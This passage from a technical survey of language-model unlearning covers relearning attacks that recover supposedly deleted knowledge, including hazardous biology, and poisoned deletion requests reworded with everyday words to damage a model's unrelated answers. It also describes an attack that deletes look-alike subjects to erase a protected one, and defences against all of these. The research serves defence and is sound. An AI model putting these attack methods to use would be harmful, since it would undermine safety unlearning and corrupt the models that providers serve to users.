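Here η is the learning rate and T is the number of training steps. λ measures how strongly moving the weights in a given direction affects the model's outputs on the clean data. It is the sum, over all clean examples, of the squared change in output when the weights move one unit in that direction. If λ is zero, clean training leaves a change in that direction as it is.

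The table applies the formula to invented values of λ, with a learning rate of 0.01.

| Clean data | λ for the damage | λ for the deletion | Steps | Damage left | Deletion left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affects mainly the damage | 3 | 0.15 | 300 | 10% | 69% |
| Affects mainly the damage | 3 | 0.15 | 3,000 | 1% | 18% |
| Affects both equally | 3 | 3 | 33 | 50% | 50% |
| Affects both equally | 3 | 3 | 300 | 10% | 10% |

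The repair succeeds if the clean data uses the exploited words in many ordinary sentences and contains nothing like the deleted records. After 300 steps, it has removed 90% of the damage and kept 69% of the deletion, but the developer has to stop in time because only 18% of the deletion would remain after 3,000 steps. If the clean data resembles the forget set, the repair fails no matter when the developer stops, because the damage and the deletion fade by the same amount. The deletion could even fade faster than the damage, which would fit what Ren and colleagues saw after NPO, where clean fine-tuning raised the forget score but barely changed common-word utility.

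Real suppressions probably overlap, because the ordinary words in a deletion request can become part of the signal for both. No choice of clean data can separate the part they share. The formula also implies that any damage the clean data affects will eventually fade, but this isn't guaranteed. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) gives a small constructed example in which reverse training leaves a model in a poor solution that further fine-tuning cannot escape.

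### Hidden or removed

If a model recovers an unlearned fact after fine-tuning on clean data that never mentions it, the fact must still have been in the weights, because the model could not have learned it again from that data.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, turned this reasoning into a test. They count a fact as removed only if the weights after unlearning would have been the same, apart from chance, had the fact been different. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948, for example. If it had been founded in 1949, a model that had truly lost the date should have ended up with the same weights. In symbols, the mutual information between the unlearned weights U(θ) and the answer Y is zero:

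I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so they tried to recover facts instead. They chose facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of major events in the 20th century, and made Llama 3 8B unlearn all of them. Then they retrained the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on 157 others. They compared the result with the original model after the same retraining:

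recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model / accuracy of the original model

For facts learned in pre-training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods tested: gradient difference, training on wrong answers, and RMU, which scrambles the model's internal representations. The unlearned models had lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on other questions. In one test, a stronger application of RMU cut accuracy on retained questions to 25%, about the level of guessing between four options, but retraining still recovered much of what the model was meant to forget.

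Deeb and Roger also checked that their test can detect hidden facts. They taught a model random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by training only the second half, so the first half still held the birthdays. Unlearning cut accuracy on the unlearned birthdays to 35%, and retraining on some of these brought accuracy on the rest back to 83%.

Results differed for facts a model had learned through ordinary fine-tuning. Using another set of random birthdays, Deeb and Roger again measured a high recovery rate after RMU, but less than 35% after the other two methods. Guessing would give about 25% if the original model answered nearly everything correctly, so these two methods may have removed most of the information. They suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which makes the changes easier to reverse. They tested only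 one such dataset, but models also learn TOFU's facts through fine-tuning, so experiments on TOFU may understate how much knowledge would return after a real deletion request about pre-training data.

The survey *SoK* concludes that methods based on reverse training suppress knowledge more than they erase it. A second survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes between suppressing a behaviour, weakening the representations behind it and truly forgetting, which it defines as matching a model retrained without the data. It finds that none of the gradient-based families it reviewed achieves true forgetting.

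### Ten examples after RMU

Deeb and Roger retrained their models on part of the forget set, which a developer repairing a model would not do. Łucki, Wei and colleagues showed in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) that fine-tuning on material outside the forget set can be enough to bring back deleted knowledge.

One of the methods they tested was RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning. It trains some of the model's lower layers to produce a fixed random vector u whenever the text concerns the forbidden subject:

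loss = |h(forget) − c × u|² + α × |h(retain) − h₀(retain)|²

Here h is the current model's activations, h₀ is the original model's, c sets the size of the random vector and α weights the retain term. The later layers receive noise when the text concerns the subject being unlearned, and normal activations otherwise. The model can therefore minimise this loss while keeping the knowledge stored in its later layers.

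Łucki and colleagues took Zephyr-7B models that had unlearned hazardous biology and fine-tuned them on 10 examples from the retain set. They made three passes over the data with one example per step, for 30 updates in total. The table gives accuracy on four-option questions about hazardous biology, on which the original model scored 64.4%. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Method | After unlearning | After 10 retain examples | Lost accuracy restored |
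|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 92% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 66% |
| Training to refuse (DPO) | 27.9% | 57.0% | 80% |

With 1,000 examples, all three models recovered fully. The "unrelated" retain examples excluded the hazardous material but still came from general biology, so the result is weaker evidence about the effect of clean data on a completely different subject.

Łucki and colleagues also tried to recover the knowledge without changing the weights. They compared the activations of the original and unlearned models to find a direction in each layer associated with the unlearning, then removed that direction while the model was running. The RMU model's accuracy rose to 64.7%, so the knowledge must still have been there. The same procedure brought the NPO model to only 45.1%, which they see as a sign that NPO unlearns more deeply. If NPO's changes are harder to reverse in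 general, that could also explain why clean fine-tuning failed to repair the damage from a poisoned request after NPO.

### Why data on other subjects can undo a deletion

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, attribute relearning to the damage unlearning does to a model's general representations. A model can become less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" by losing the fact, or by losing some of what it knows about capitals or about how such sentences continue. When they made a model unlearn this fact, the update affected "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly. Later training on other text repairs the general representations, which also restores the deleted fact.

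They tested this explanation in 50 unlearning runs, each followed by fine-tuning on different facts from the same field. What the model forgot before its loss on retained text had risen by 0.1% stayed forgotten, while later forgetting could usually be reversed. The unlearning that Ren and colleagues studied did far more collateral damage, judging by the drop in clean utility after honest requests, although clean utility is a different measure from loss on retained text.

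Fine-tuning on text with the same form as the deleted material can bring it back more effectively than fine-tuning on text about the same subject. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made Llama-2-7B forget 10 of TOFU's invented authors and tested whether it could still give their full names. They then fine-tuned it either on other questions about the same authors or on questions asking for the full names of different authors. After 50 steps of reverse training, the questions about the same authors didn't bring back any names, but the questions asking for different authors' names brought back the forgotten ones within a few updates. An answer counted only if it contained the exact full name, so familiar wording, which might raise a ROUGE-L score, can't explain the recovery.

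Yoon and colleagues found why fine-tuning brings back deleted names by measuring the loss separately on the names and on the standard phrasing around them, such as "The full name of the author is". Unlearning had raised the loss on the phrasing more than on the names. Fine-tuning on the same phrasing with other names lowered the loss on the phrasing again, which also brought back the forgotten names.

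This makes it hard to separate the two suppressions left by a poisoned request, the attacker's damage and the requested deletion. The attacker deliberately ties the damage to everyday words, and much of the deletion seems to depend on everyday phrasing too. Clean data that restores normal responses to ordinary wording is therefore likely to weaken both. Ren and colleagues' clean dataset may have been an especially bad choice for preserving the deletion because it closely resembled the deleted data.

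### Recent results on ordinary fine-tuning

Developers often adapt a model after unlearning without meaning to recover the deleted knowledge. In *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made Zephyr-7B unlearn hazardous biology and then fine-tuned it on school mathematics problems or news classification. The unlearning methods NPO and RMU both lost their effect as fine-tuning went on. RMU suppressed the knowledge better at the start but weakened faster.

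Not all of these experiments show how much of the recovered knowledge a model trained without the deleted data would also have learned. Fazel and colleagues measured this for knowledge graphs by giving the same further training to a model retrained without the deleted facts. In one of their main tests, under the worst of 48 training configurations, a model treated with the stronger of two existing unlearning methods regained 76% of the erased knowledge on top of what the retrained model picked up. They also added three existing defences against relearning to that method, and none reduced the excess recovery by more than 11%.

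Further training doesn't always bring back deleted knowledge, however. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports tests on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters that had to forget 1% of TOFU. When the model had been unlearned with gradient difference, further training on the retain set raised its leakage score from 0.178 to 0.240. The score barely changed with reverse training alone (from 0.187 to 0.185) and fell with NPO (from 0.181 to 0.148). All three unlearned models still leaked more, before and after the extra training, than a model retrained without the deleted data, which scored about 0.07.

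Newer methods designed to resist relearning hold up better in their developers' tests. Wang and colleagues report that theirs was 23% more robust than RMU on average over six fine-tuning tasks. Sondej and Yang report that, after an attempt at relearning, their method had reduced accuracy on hazardous questions more than 30 times as much as the best older method they tried. These tests used forget sets that had not been poisoned. If a method makes everything it suppresses harder to restore, it will also make the damage from a poisoned request harder to repair.

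### Choosing clean data far from the forget set

A developer might try to repair the language model with data that has little in common with the deleted records. In the simple model, such data has a high λ for the damage and a low λ for the deletion. It would have to avoid the subject and sentence patterns of the forget set but contain the exploited words, which the developer doesn't know.

Fine-tuning on a distant subject doesn't seem to be enough to keep deleted knowledge from returning, as the experiments with mathematics and news showed. Earlier research had found that data on a closer subject brings back more, but Yoon and colleagues point out that the closer datasets were also larger, so the models trained on them for more steps. When they used the same number of steps for every dataset, most of the difference disappeared. In a test on forgotten Harry Potter knowledge, meaningless Latin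 filler text restored about as much as text about the books. They measured recovery by overlap with the original model's answers, so some of it may have been general fluency.

Training on text with a different sentence form looks more promising for keeping the deletion, but it could also weaken the repair. The TOFU attack suppressed answers to questions, and training on plain documents with the same words might not restore those answers.

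The developer could also leave out any clean example whose gradient has a positive inner product with the ordinary training gradient of the deleted records, because training on that example would tend to bring the records back. Yoon and colleagues' measurements support this idea, because the gradients of the name questions about other authors were much more similar to those of the forgotten questions than the gradients of the less harmful dataset were. The developer would have to repeat the check during training as the gradients changed, and keep the deleted records until the repair was finished.

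The training method matters too. Yoon and colleagues found that LoRA brought forgotten names back faster than full fine-tuning, so the repair that needs the least computing power could be the most likely to bring back deleted knowledge. No published study appears to have varied the clean data or the training method when repairing a model after a poisoned request.

### Adding the forget loss again

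The developer could also keep suppressing the deleted facts during the repair:

total loss = L(clean data) + μ × forget loss

The weight μ sets how strongly the forget loss counts. If the developer computes this loss on the submitted forget set, it trains the harmful suppression back into the model while the clean data is meant to remove it. The combined objective is also nearly the same as the original unlearning objective, which did not stop the attack, so the clean data would have to cover the exploited words much better than the original retain set did.

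If the forget loss used the deleted records in their original wording, it would no longer favour the attacker's words. But a developer who has those records and the model from before the unlearning can run the unlearning again from that model. NPO needs a frozen copy of the earlier model anyway. Repair with a forget loss would be more useful if the developer had discarded the earlier model, or had since made many other updates that would be expensive to repeat.

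A forget loss doesn't guarantee that the deletion will last. Sondej and Yang saw this with Circuit Breakers, a method that pushes a model's internal representations of unwanted text away from their original values while preserving those of normal text. In a test on cybersecurity knowledge, the loss that preserved the representations of normal text abruptly reversed the earlier forgetting, even though the forget loss was still active.

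Applying the forget loss in a short second phase, after the repair, might work better. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, tested safety training, harmful behaviour and the sentiment of a model's writing, and found that models relearned a behaviour weakened by later training faster than they had first learned it. If suppression from unlearning behaves the same way, a few steps on the original records could restore the deletion, but a few on the reworded records could restore the damage just as quickly. No one appears to have tested either the combined loss or the second phase on a model damaged by a poisoned deletion request.

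## Changes to the unlearning method itself

Repairing a model after a poisoned deletion tends to bring back deleted facts, so a developer would do better to prevent the damage during unlearning. Ren and colleagues proposed a new training objective to do this and tested it against their own attack. Other researchers have changed the retain loss, the source of the forget set or the forget loss, mostly to solve other problems. Nobody appears to have tested their methods on a reworded deletion request.

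### Scope-aware unlearning

The usual objective never shows the model a forget question and a retain question in one prompt, which Ren and colleagues see as a reason why words from a deletion request can disrupt its answers to unrelated questions. Their method, scope-aware unlearning, adds the missing prompts. In each batch, the program joins a forget question to a retain question and trains the model to answer the retain question:

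total loss = unlearning loss + η × L(retain answer | forget question, retain question)

Here L is the ordinary fine-tuning loss and η is the weight of the new term. A joined prompt might be "Who wrote 'Watermelon on the Moon'? Where is the Eiffel Tower?", with "Paris" as the desired answer. The new term does not include the answer to the book question, which the forget loss still suppresses.

This method needs no filter because any word the attacker adds to the forget questions also appears in the joined prompts, where the model has to answer normally. In the earlier example, the word appeared in 40 of every 100 forget questions and 1 of every 100 retain questions. If the program makes one joined prompt for each retain question, about 41 of every 100 joined prompts contain the word. The objective then suppresses the answer in 40 of about 82 prompts that contain the word, instead of 40 of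 41, so the word no longer predicts whether the model should answer. The developer doesn't have to know which word the attacker chose, or even whether there is an attacker.

The table shows the results of a poisoned request to forget 10% of TOFU, without and with the new term. For comparison, the last column gives the common-word utility after an honest request.

| Model and method | Forget score | Clean utility | Common-word utility | Common-word utility, honest request |
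|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, gradient difference | 0.008 → 0.199 | 0.752 → 0.750 | 0.160 → 0.684 | 0.683 |
| Llama, NPO | 0.225 → 0.256 | 0.765 → 0.763 | 0.217 → 0.734 | 0.732 |
| Llama, IDK | 0.029 → 0.029 | 0.574 → 0.689 | 0.164 → 0.596 | 0.496 |
| Llama, average | 0.087 → 0.161 | 0.697 → 0.734 | 0.180 → 0.671 | 0.637 |
| Mistral, gradient difference | 0.002 → 0.005 | 0.378 → 0.410 | 0.056 → 0.216 | 0.405 |
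| Mistral, NPO | 0.068 → 0.007 | 0.584 → 0.438 | 0.012 → 0.198 | 0.556 |
| Mistral, IDK | 0.027 → 0.029 | 0.515 → 0.455 | 0.192 → 0.373 | 0.437 |
| Mistral, average | 0.032 → 0.014 | 0.492 → 0.434 | 0.087 → 0.262 | 0.466 |

On Llama, the method fully restored common-word utility with all three kinds of unlearning, including NPO, where continued fine-tuning had restored almost none. On Mistral, it restored about 46% of the lost utility on average, ranging from 34% with NPO to 74% with IDK. Continued fine-tuning had restored 33% on Mistral, but with a much higher forget score (0.304 against 0.014).

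The main drawback on Llama was a higher forget score with gradient difference. At 0.199, the score was still well below the roughly 0.39 of a model that has never seen the authors, so the increase isn't evidence that the model retained the facts. On Mistral, the main drawback was lower clean utility, which fell by a quarter with NPO. With a 5% forget set, clean utility for NPO on Mistral fell from 0.566 to 0.412, and the forget score rose from 0.153 to 0.255.

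The forget loss may have outweighed the new term on Mistral, since the same settings had made that model forget more thoroughly even after an honest request. If so, a larger η might help.

The method also worked with LoRA, though less completely with gradient difference. There it raised common-word utility from 0.093 to 0.458, compared with 0.737 after an honest request. With NPO, it raised utility from 0.345 to 0.763. The forget score in the NPO run was 0.473, but it was 0.426 after an honest request, so NPO with LoRA deleted little even when the request was honest.

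The attacker in these tests didn't adapt to the defence. One who did could request the deletion of genuine, unaltered records chosen to do harm, and the new term would then have no unusual wording to neutralise. The joined prompts might still limit the damage, but that is a guess.

### Adding noise to the retain loss

Honest deletion requests can create a milder version of the same problem. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) made Zephyr-7B unlearn hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, then gave it general-knowledge questions with four possible answers. In each question they replaced one wrong answer with a virus name that appeared often in the forget set. This shouldn't have made the questions harder, but accuracy fell by 23% on average after RMU and similar methods, and by 43% after NPO and other methods based on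 preference optimisation.

Their remedy, random noise augmentation, changes the retain loss. Many retain losses train the model to match a frozen copy of the original on retain text. The program adds a little random noise to one layer of the frozen copy, so that the model has to match a slightly different target each time. For RMU, with the noise in the layer being compared, the retain loss becomes

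retain loss = |h(retain) − (h₀(retain) + δ)|²

where h and h₀ are the activations of the current and original models, and δ is a fresh random vector whose entries have mean zero and variance ν. The aim is to make the model less sensitive to small shifts in its activations, including the shift caused by a stray word from the forget set.

Dang and colleagues also derive the probability that a model trained with noise cancels the effect of a stray word:

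probability ≈ 1/2 − (1/π) × arctan(√(s/ν) / (1 + r))

Here s is the variance of the shift the word causes, and r compares the size of the loss gradient with and without the word. If s equals ν and r is 1, the probability is about 35%. Quadrupling ν raises the probability to 42%, but no amount of noise raises it above 50%.

This is a weak guarantee, and it assumes that the noise used in training reappears in the finished model's activations. The RMU formula gives some reason to doubt that assumption. The noise δ averages zero, so it makes individual steps noisier without changing the average gradient.

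The experiments are better evidence. Adding noise recovered an average of 66% of the lost accuracy for RMU and its relatives, and 52% for the preference methods. For NPO, it recovered 61% when the retain loss measured the difference from the original model by KL divergence (a measure of how far two probability distributions differ), but 18.5% when the retain loss used squared error. Scores on most other benchmarks changed by less than a percentage point, though too much noise lowered accuracy.

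It is unclear how much random noise would help against a poisoned request, where the attacker has strengthened the link between an everyday word and the forget set. Unlike the joined prompts, random noise doesn't teach the model to answer normally when that word appears. It also requires a retain loss that copies the original model, whereas gradient difference trains on the correct answers.

### Letting the requester supply only a name

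A provider could also stop accepting text from requesters. *From Anchors to Supervision* proposes a method called MAGE, in which the requester gives a name and perhaps a short description, and the provider writes the forget set from what the model recalls.

The program asks the model about the person 10 times and extracts the people, places and works it mentions. It keeps those that appear in at least 20% or 30% of the answers, depending on the benchmark, then asks about each of them in connection with the person. The program follows paths through the resulting network of associations, favouring the strongest links, and has the model write questions whose answer is the person's name. For the neighbour set, it also writes questions about associated people that the model should still be able to answer after unlearning. The process took about 88 rounds of questioning per person on RWKU and 14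 on TOFU.

The table gives results for Llama-2-7B on eight famous people from RWKU. Lower is better in the first column of scores and higher is better in the other two.

| Unlearning method and source of the forget set | Knowledge of the person | Closely related knowledge | General trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.678 | 0.690 | 0.406 |
| Gradient difference, benchmark's own set | 0.526 | 0.645 | 0.371 |
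| Gradient difference, MAGE | 0.486 | 0.584 | 0.247 |
| NPO, benchmark's own set | 0.640 | 0.651 | 0.405 |
| NPO, MAGE | 0.330 | 0.404 | 0.166 |

MAGE made the model forget more than the benchmark's own forget set did, but it also did more damage to other knowledge. On TOFU, where the model knows less about each author, MAGE made it forget less. With NPO, ROUGE-L recall fell from 0.949 to 0.249 using MAGE, and to 0.034 using TOFU's original questions. MAGE recovered facts such as birthplaces and awards but missed the parents' occupations, so a real deletion could leave some details in place.

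In another test, it made little difference whether the statements in the forget set were true. This may be because the training mainly lowers the probability of the person's name, which is the answer to every question, rather than targeting any one fact.

Accepting only a name from the requester prevents the attack that Ren and colleagues demonstrated, because the attacker no longer writes the questions. It also stops requesters from submitting other people's records or facts the model never learned. An attacker can still impersonate someone or choose a name whose deletion does harm. An attacker who contributed to the training data might also have influenced what the model associates with that name. The short description is also text from a stranger, so the provider would have to check it or do without it. These are inferences from the design, since the main experiments include no attacker.

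### When deleting one subject damages another

The choice of which names to delete can be a serious weakness. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who want a model to lose its knowledge of a subject they aren't allowed to delete. They instead ask to delete permitted subjects that the model represents with similar activations. The names needn't look related, so a reviewer may see nothing wrong with the request.

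The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with reverse training and NPO. Another model graded answers about each subject from 0 to 1. The attacks lowered the target's score by 0.331 on average, while random requests of the same size lowered it by 0.052. Honest users could cause the same damage by accident.

Their defence, superposition-aware unlearning protection (SAUP), leaves the unlearning step unchanged. Beforehand, it compares the requested subjects with a list of subjects the provider wants to protect and flags any pair with very similar activations in at least one layer. Afterwards, it retrains the model on the flagged protected subjects while trying to keep the requested ones deleted. Let p be the gradient for the protected subjects and d the ordinary training gradient for the deleted ones. If their inner product is positive, SAUP removes the part of p that would also restore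 the deleted subjects:

new p = p − ((p · d) / |d|²) × d

With two weights, p = (3, 1) and d = (2, 0), the inner product is 6 and the new p is (0, 1). The repair then uses only the second weight, which doesn't affect the deleted subject. The full objective also keeps raising the loss on the deleted subjects, pushes their activations away from those of the protected subjects, and includes training on unrelated subjects to preserve the model's knowledge of them.

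The table averages the scores over three datasets and both unlearning methods.

| Model and subjects | Before unlearning | After the attack | After SAUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, protected target | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| Llama, requested deletions | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Llama, unrelated | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Qwen, protected target | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Qwen, requested deletions | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
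| Qwen, unrelated | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

On Llama, SAUP restored about 85% of the lost knowledge of the target but also undid about 39% of the requested deletion. On Qwen, it restored about 66% and undid about 7%, although unlearning had removed much less from Qwen. In a further test on Llama, training on the protected subjects alone, without the extra constraints, brought the score on the deleted subjects back to 0.583, compared with 0.367 under the full method. The target's score was also somewhat higher without the constraints (0.883 against 0.800).

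SAUP probably wouldn't detect a reworded request, because an everyday word isn't a subject on the provider's list. Its repair step could still help if the developer identified the word some other way. They could then train on ordinary questions containing the word and remove the part of each update that would restore the deleted records. This is similar to leaving out clean examples whose gradients favour the deleted records, but it changes the update instead of discarding the example. The repair step hasn't been tested on that attack.

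### Making a deletion harder to reverse

Other researchers have tried to make a deletion survive further training. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, use sharpness-aware minimisation, a technique originally meant to help models generalise. Instead of lowering the forget loss only at the current weights θ, the program lowers the worst value it could take after a small change δ:

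minimise over θ: [maximum of forget loss(θ + δ) for |δ| ≤ ρ] + λ × retain loss(θ)

The maximum stands in for someone who changes the weights to bring the knowledge back, and ρ limits how far they can go. Finding the exact maximum at every step would be slow, so the program approximates it by moving a distance ρ in the direction that raises the forget loss fastest:

δ = ρ × gradient / length of gradient

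Sharpness-aware minimisation shifts the weights a distance ρ in the direction that most increases the forget loss, computes a new gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. This favours solutions where the forget loss stays low for nearby weights too, so a few steps of later training are less likely to undo the deletion. If ρ is too small, the method barely helps, and if it is too large, it interferes with the unlearning.

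Fan and colleagues used NPO to make Zephyr-7B unlearn hazardous biology, which lowered its accuracy on the test questions to 26%. After one pass over 20 of the deleted examples, accuracy was 43% with ordinary NPO but only 30% with the sharpness-aware version. After one pass over 60 examples, it was 63% with ordinary NPO and 55% with the sharpness-aware version, so the latter slowed relearning without preventing it. The sharpness-aware version also resisted fine-tuning on news, mathematics and film reviews better than ordinary NPO did.

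Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, found the benefit of sharpness-aware training inconsistent when they tested it on Llama-3.1-8B with a different attack. They offer another explanation of why deletions are so easy to reverse. A model's activations vary mostly along a few dominant directions, which many texts share, and much less along a large number of minor ones. Unlearning mainly changes the dominant directions, and relearning restores those first. For a direction in which activations have variance σ², they estimate that after T steps

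share of the change undone ≈ 1 − exp(−c × σ² × T)

where c is a constant. If one direction has 100 times the variance of another, relearning will have undone only about 2% of the change in the second by the time it has undone 90% in the first. The formula relies on a linear approximation of training and assumes that the relearning data resembles the forget set.

Their method, minor component unlearning, finds the average activation on the forget set and the directions of greatest variation around it. It removes these from the activations before computing the forget loss:

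h′ = h − Σₖ (h · vₖ) vₖ

Each vₖ is a removed direction of length 1. The forget loss then mostly rewards changes in the minor directions. The method works best with CIR, Sondej and Yang's technique for filtering common representations out of the unlearning gradient. The table shows accuracy on 20% of the deleted questions, before and after an attacker retrained the models on the other 80%.

| Deleted knowledge | Original model | CIR, before → after relearning | CIR with minor components, before → after relearning |
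|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 57.6% | 20.2% → 37.2% | 25.9% → 31.6% |
| Biology | 64.0% | 22.1% → 29.7% | 22.8% → 26.4% |
| Dates of events | 68.4% | 32.7% → 39.4% | 25.9% → 30.9% |

General knowledge scores fell only slightly, from 65.1% to between 63.8% and 64.7%. Without CIR, the method was much less effective. In one cybersecurity test, it lowered accuracy after relearning only from 55.8% to 52.0%. As a control, Xiao and colleagues removed the same number of random or middle-ranking directions instead of the dominant ones. Cybersecurity accuracy after relearning was about 37%, no better than with CIR alone.

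### Whether resistance would help after a poisoned request

Clean fine-tuning would be a more useful repair if it could undo the attacker's damage without undoing a resistant deletion. There appears to be no published test of this, so any prediction has to rest on how the methods work.

Sharpness-aware training would probably also make the damage harder to repair. It lowers the forget loss on the whole submitted set, including the reworded questions, and is designed to keep it low when the weights change. Fine-tuning on clean data to restore normal answers to questions with the exploited words would work against that training, so the developer might need to fine-tune for longer, which would make the deleted facts more likely to return.

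The minor-components method could work better. If a third of the forget questions contain the same word, that word may account for enough of the variation to be among the dominant directions. The method would then steer the unlearning away from it and towards directions more specific to the deleted facts. Any damage left in the dominant directions would be the easiest part for clean data to reverse, so a repair could undo that damage without also restoring the deleted facts.

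But the attacker's insertions made up only about 2% of the text, and the main cybersecurity and biology tests removed only 32 and 8 directions respectively. If the word's effect lies in the minor directions that remain, the method could make the damage as durable as the deletion. A developer could check this before unlearning by comparing questions with and without a suspected word and measuring how much of the difference lies in the directions to be removed.

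Combining a resistant forget loss with the scope-aware term looks more promising than a later repair, because the joined prompts would limit the damage before it became hard to reverse. The results on Llama suggest that little damage would remain, but on Mistral more than half of the lost common-word utility was still missing, and a resistant method might make that loss hard to reverse. Unlearning the planted association afterwards may not work either, because Shankar and colleagues class backdoors among the threats that require true forgetting, not just suppression. A developer who tried the combination would therefore need to test the new model on ordinary questions that use words from the request before discarding the earlier model.
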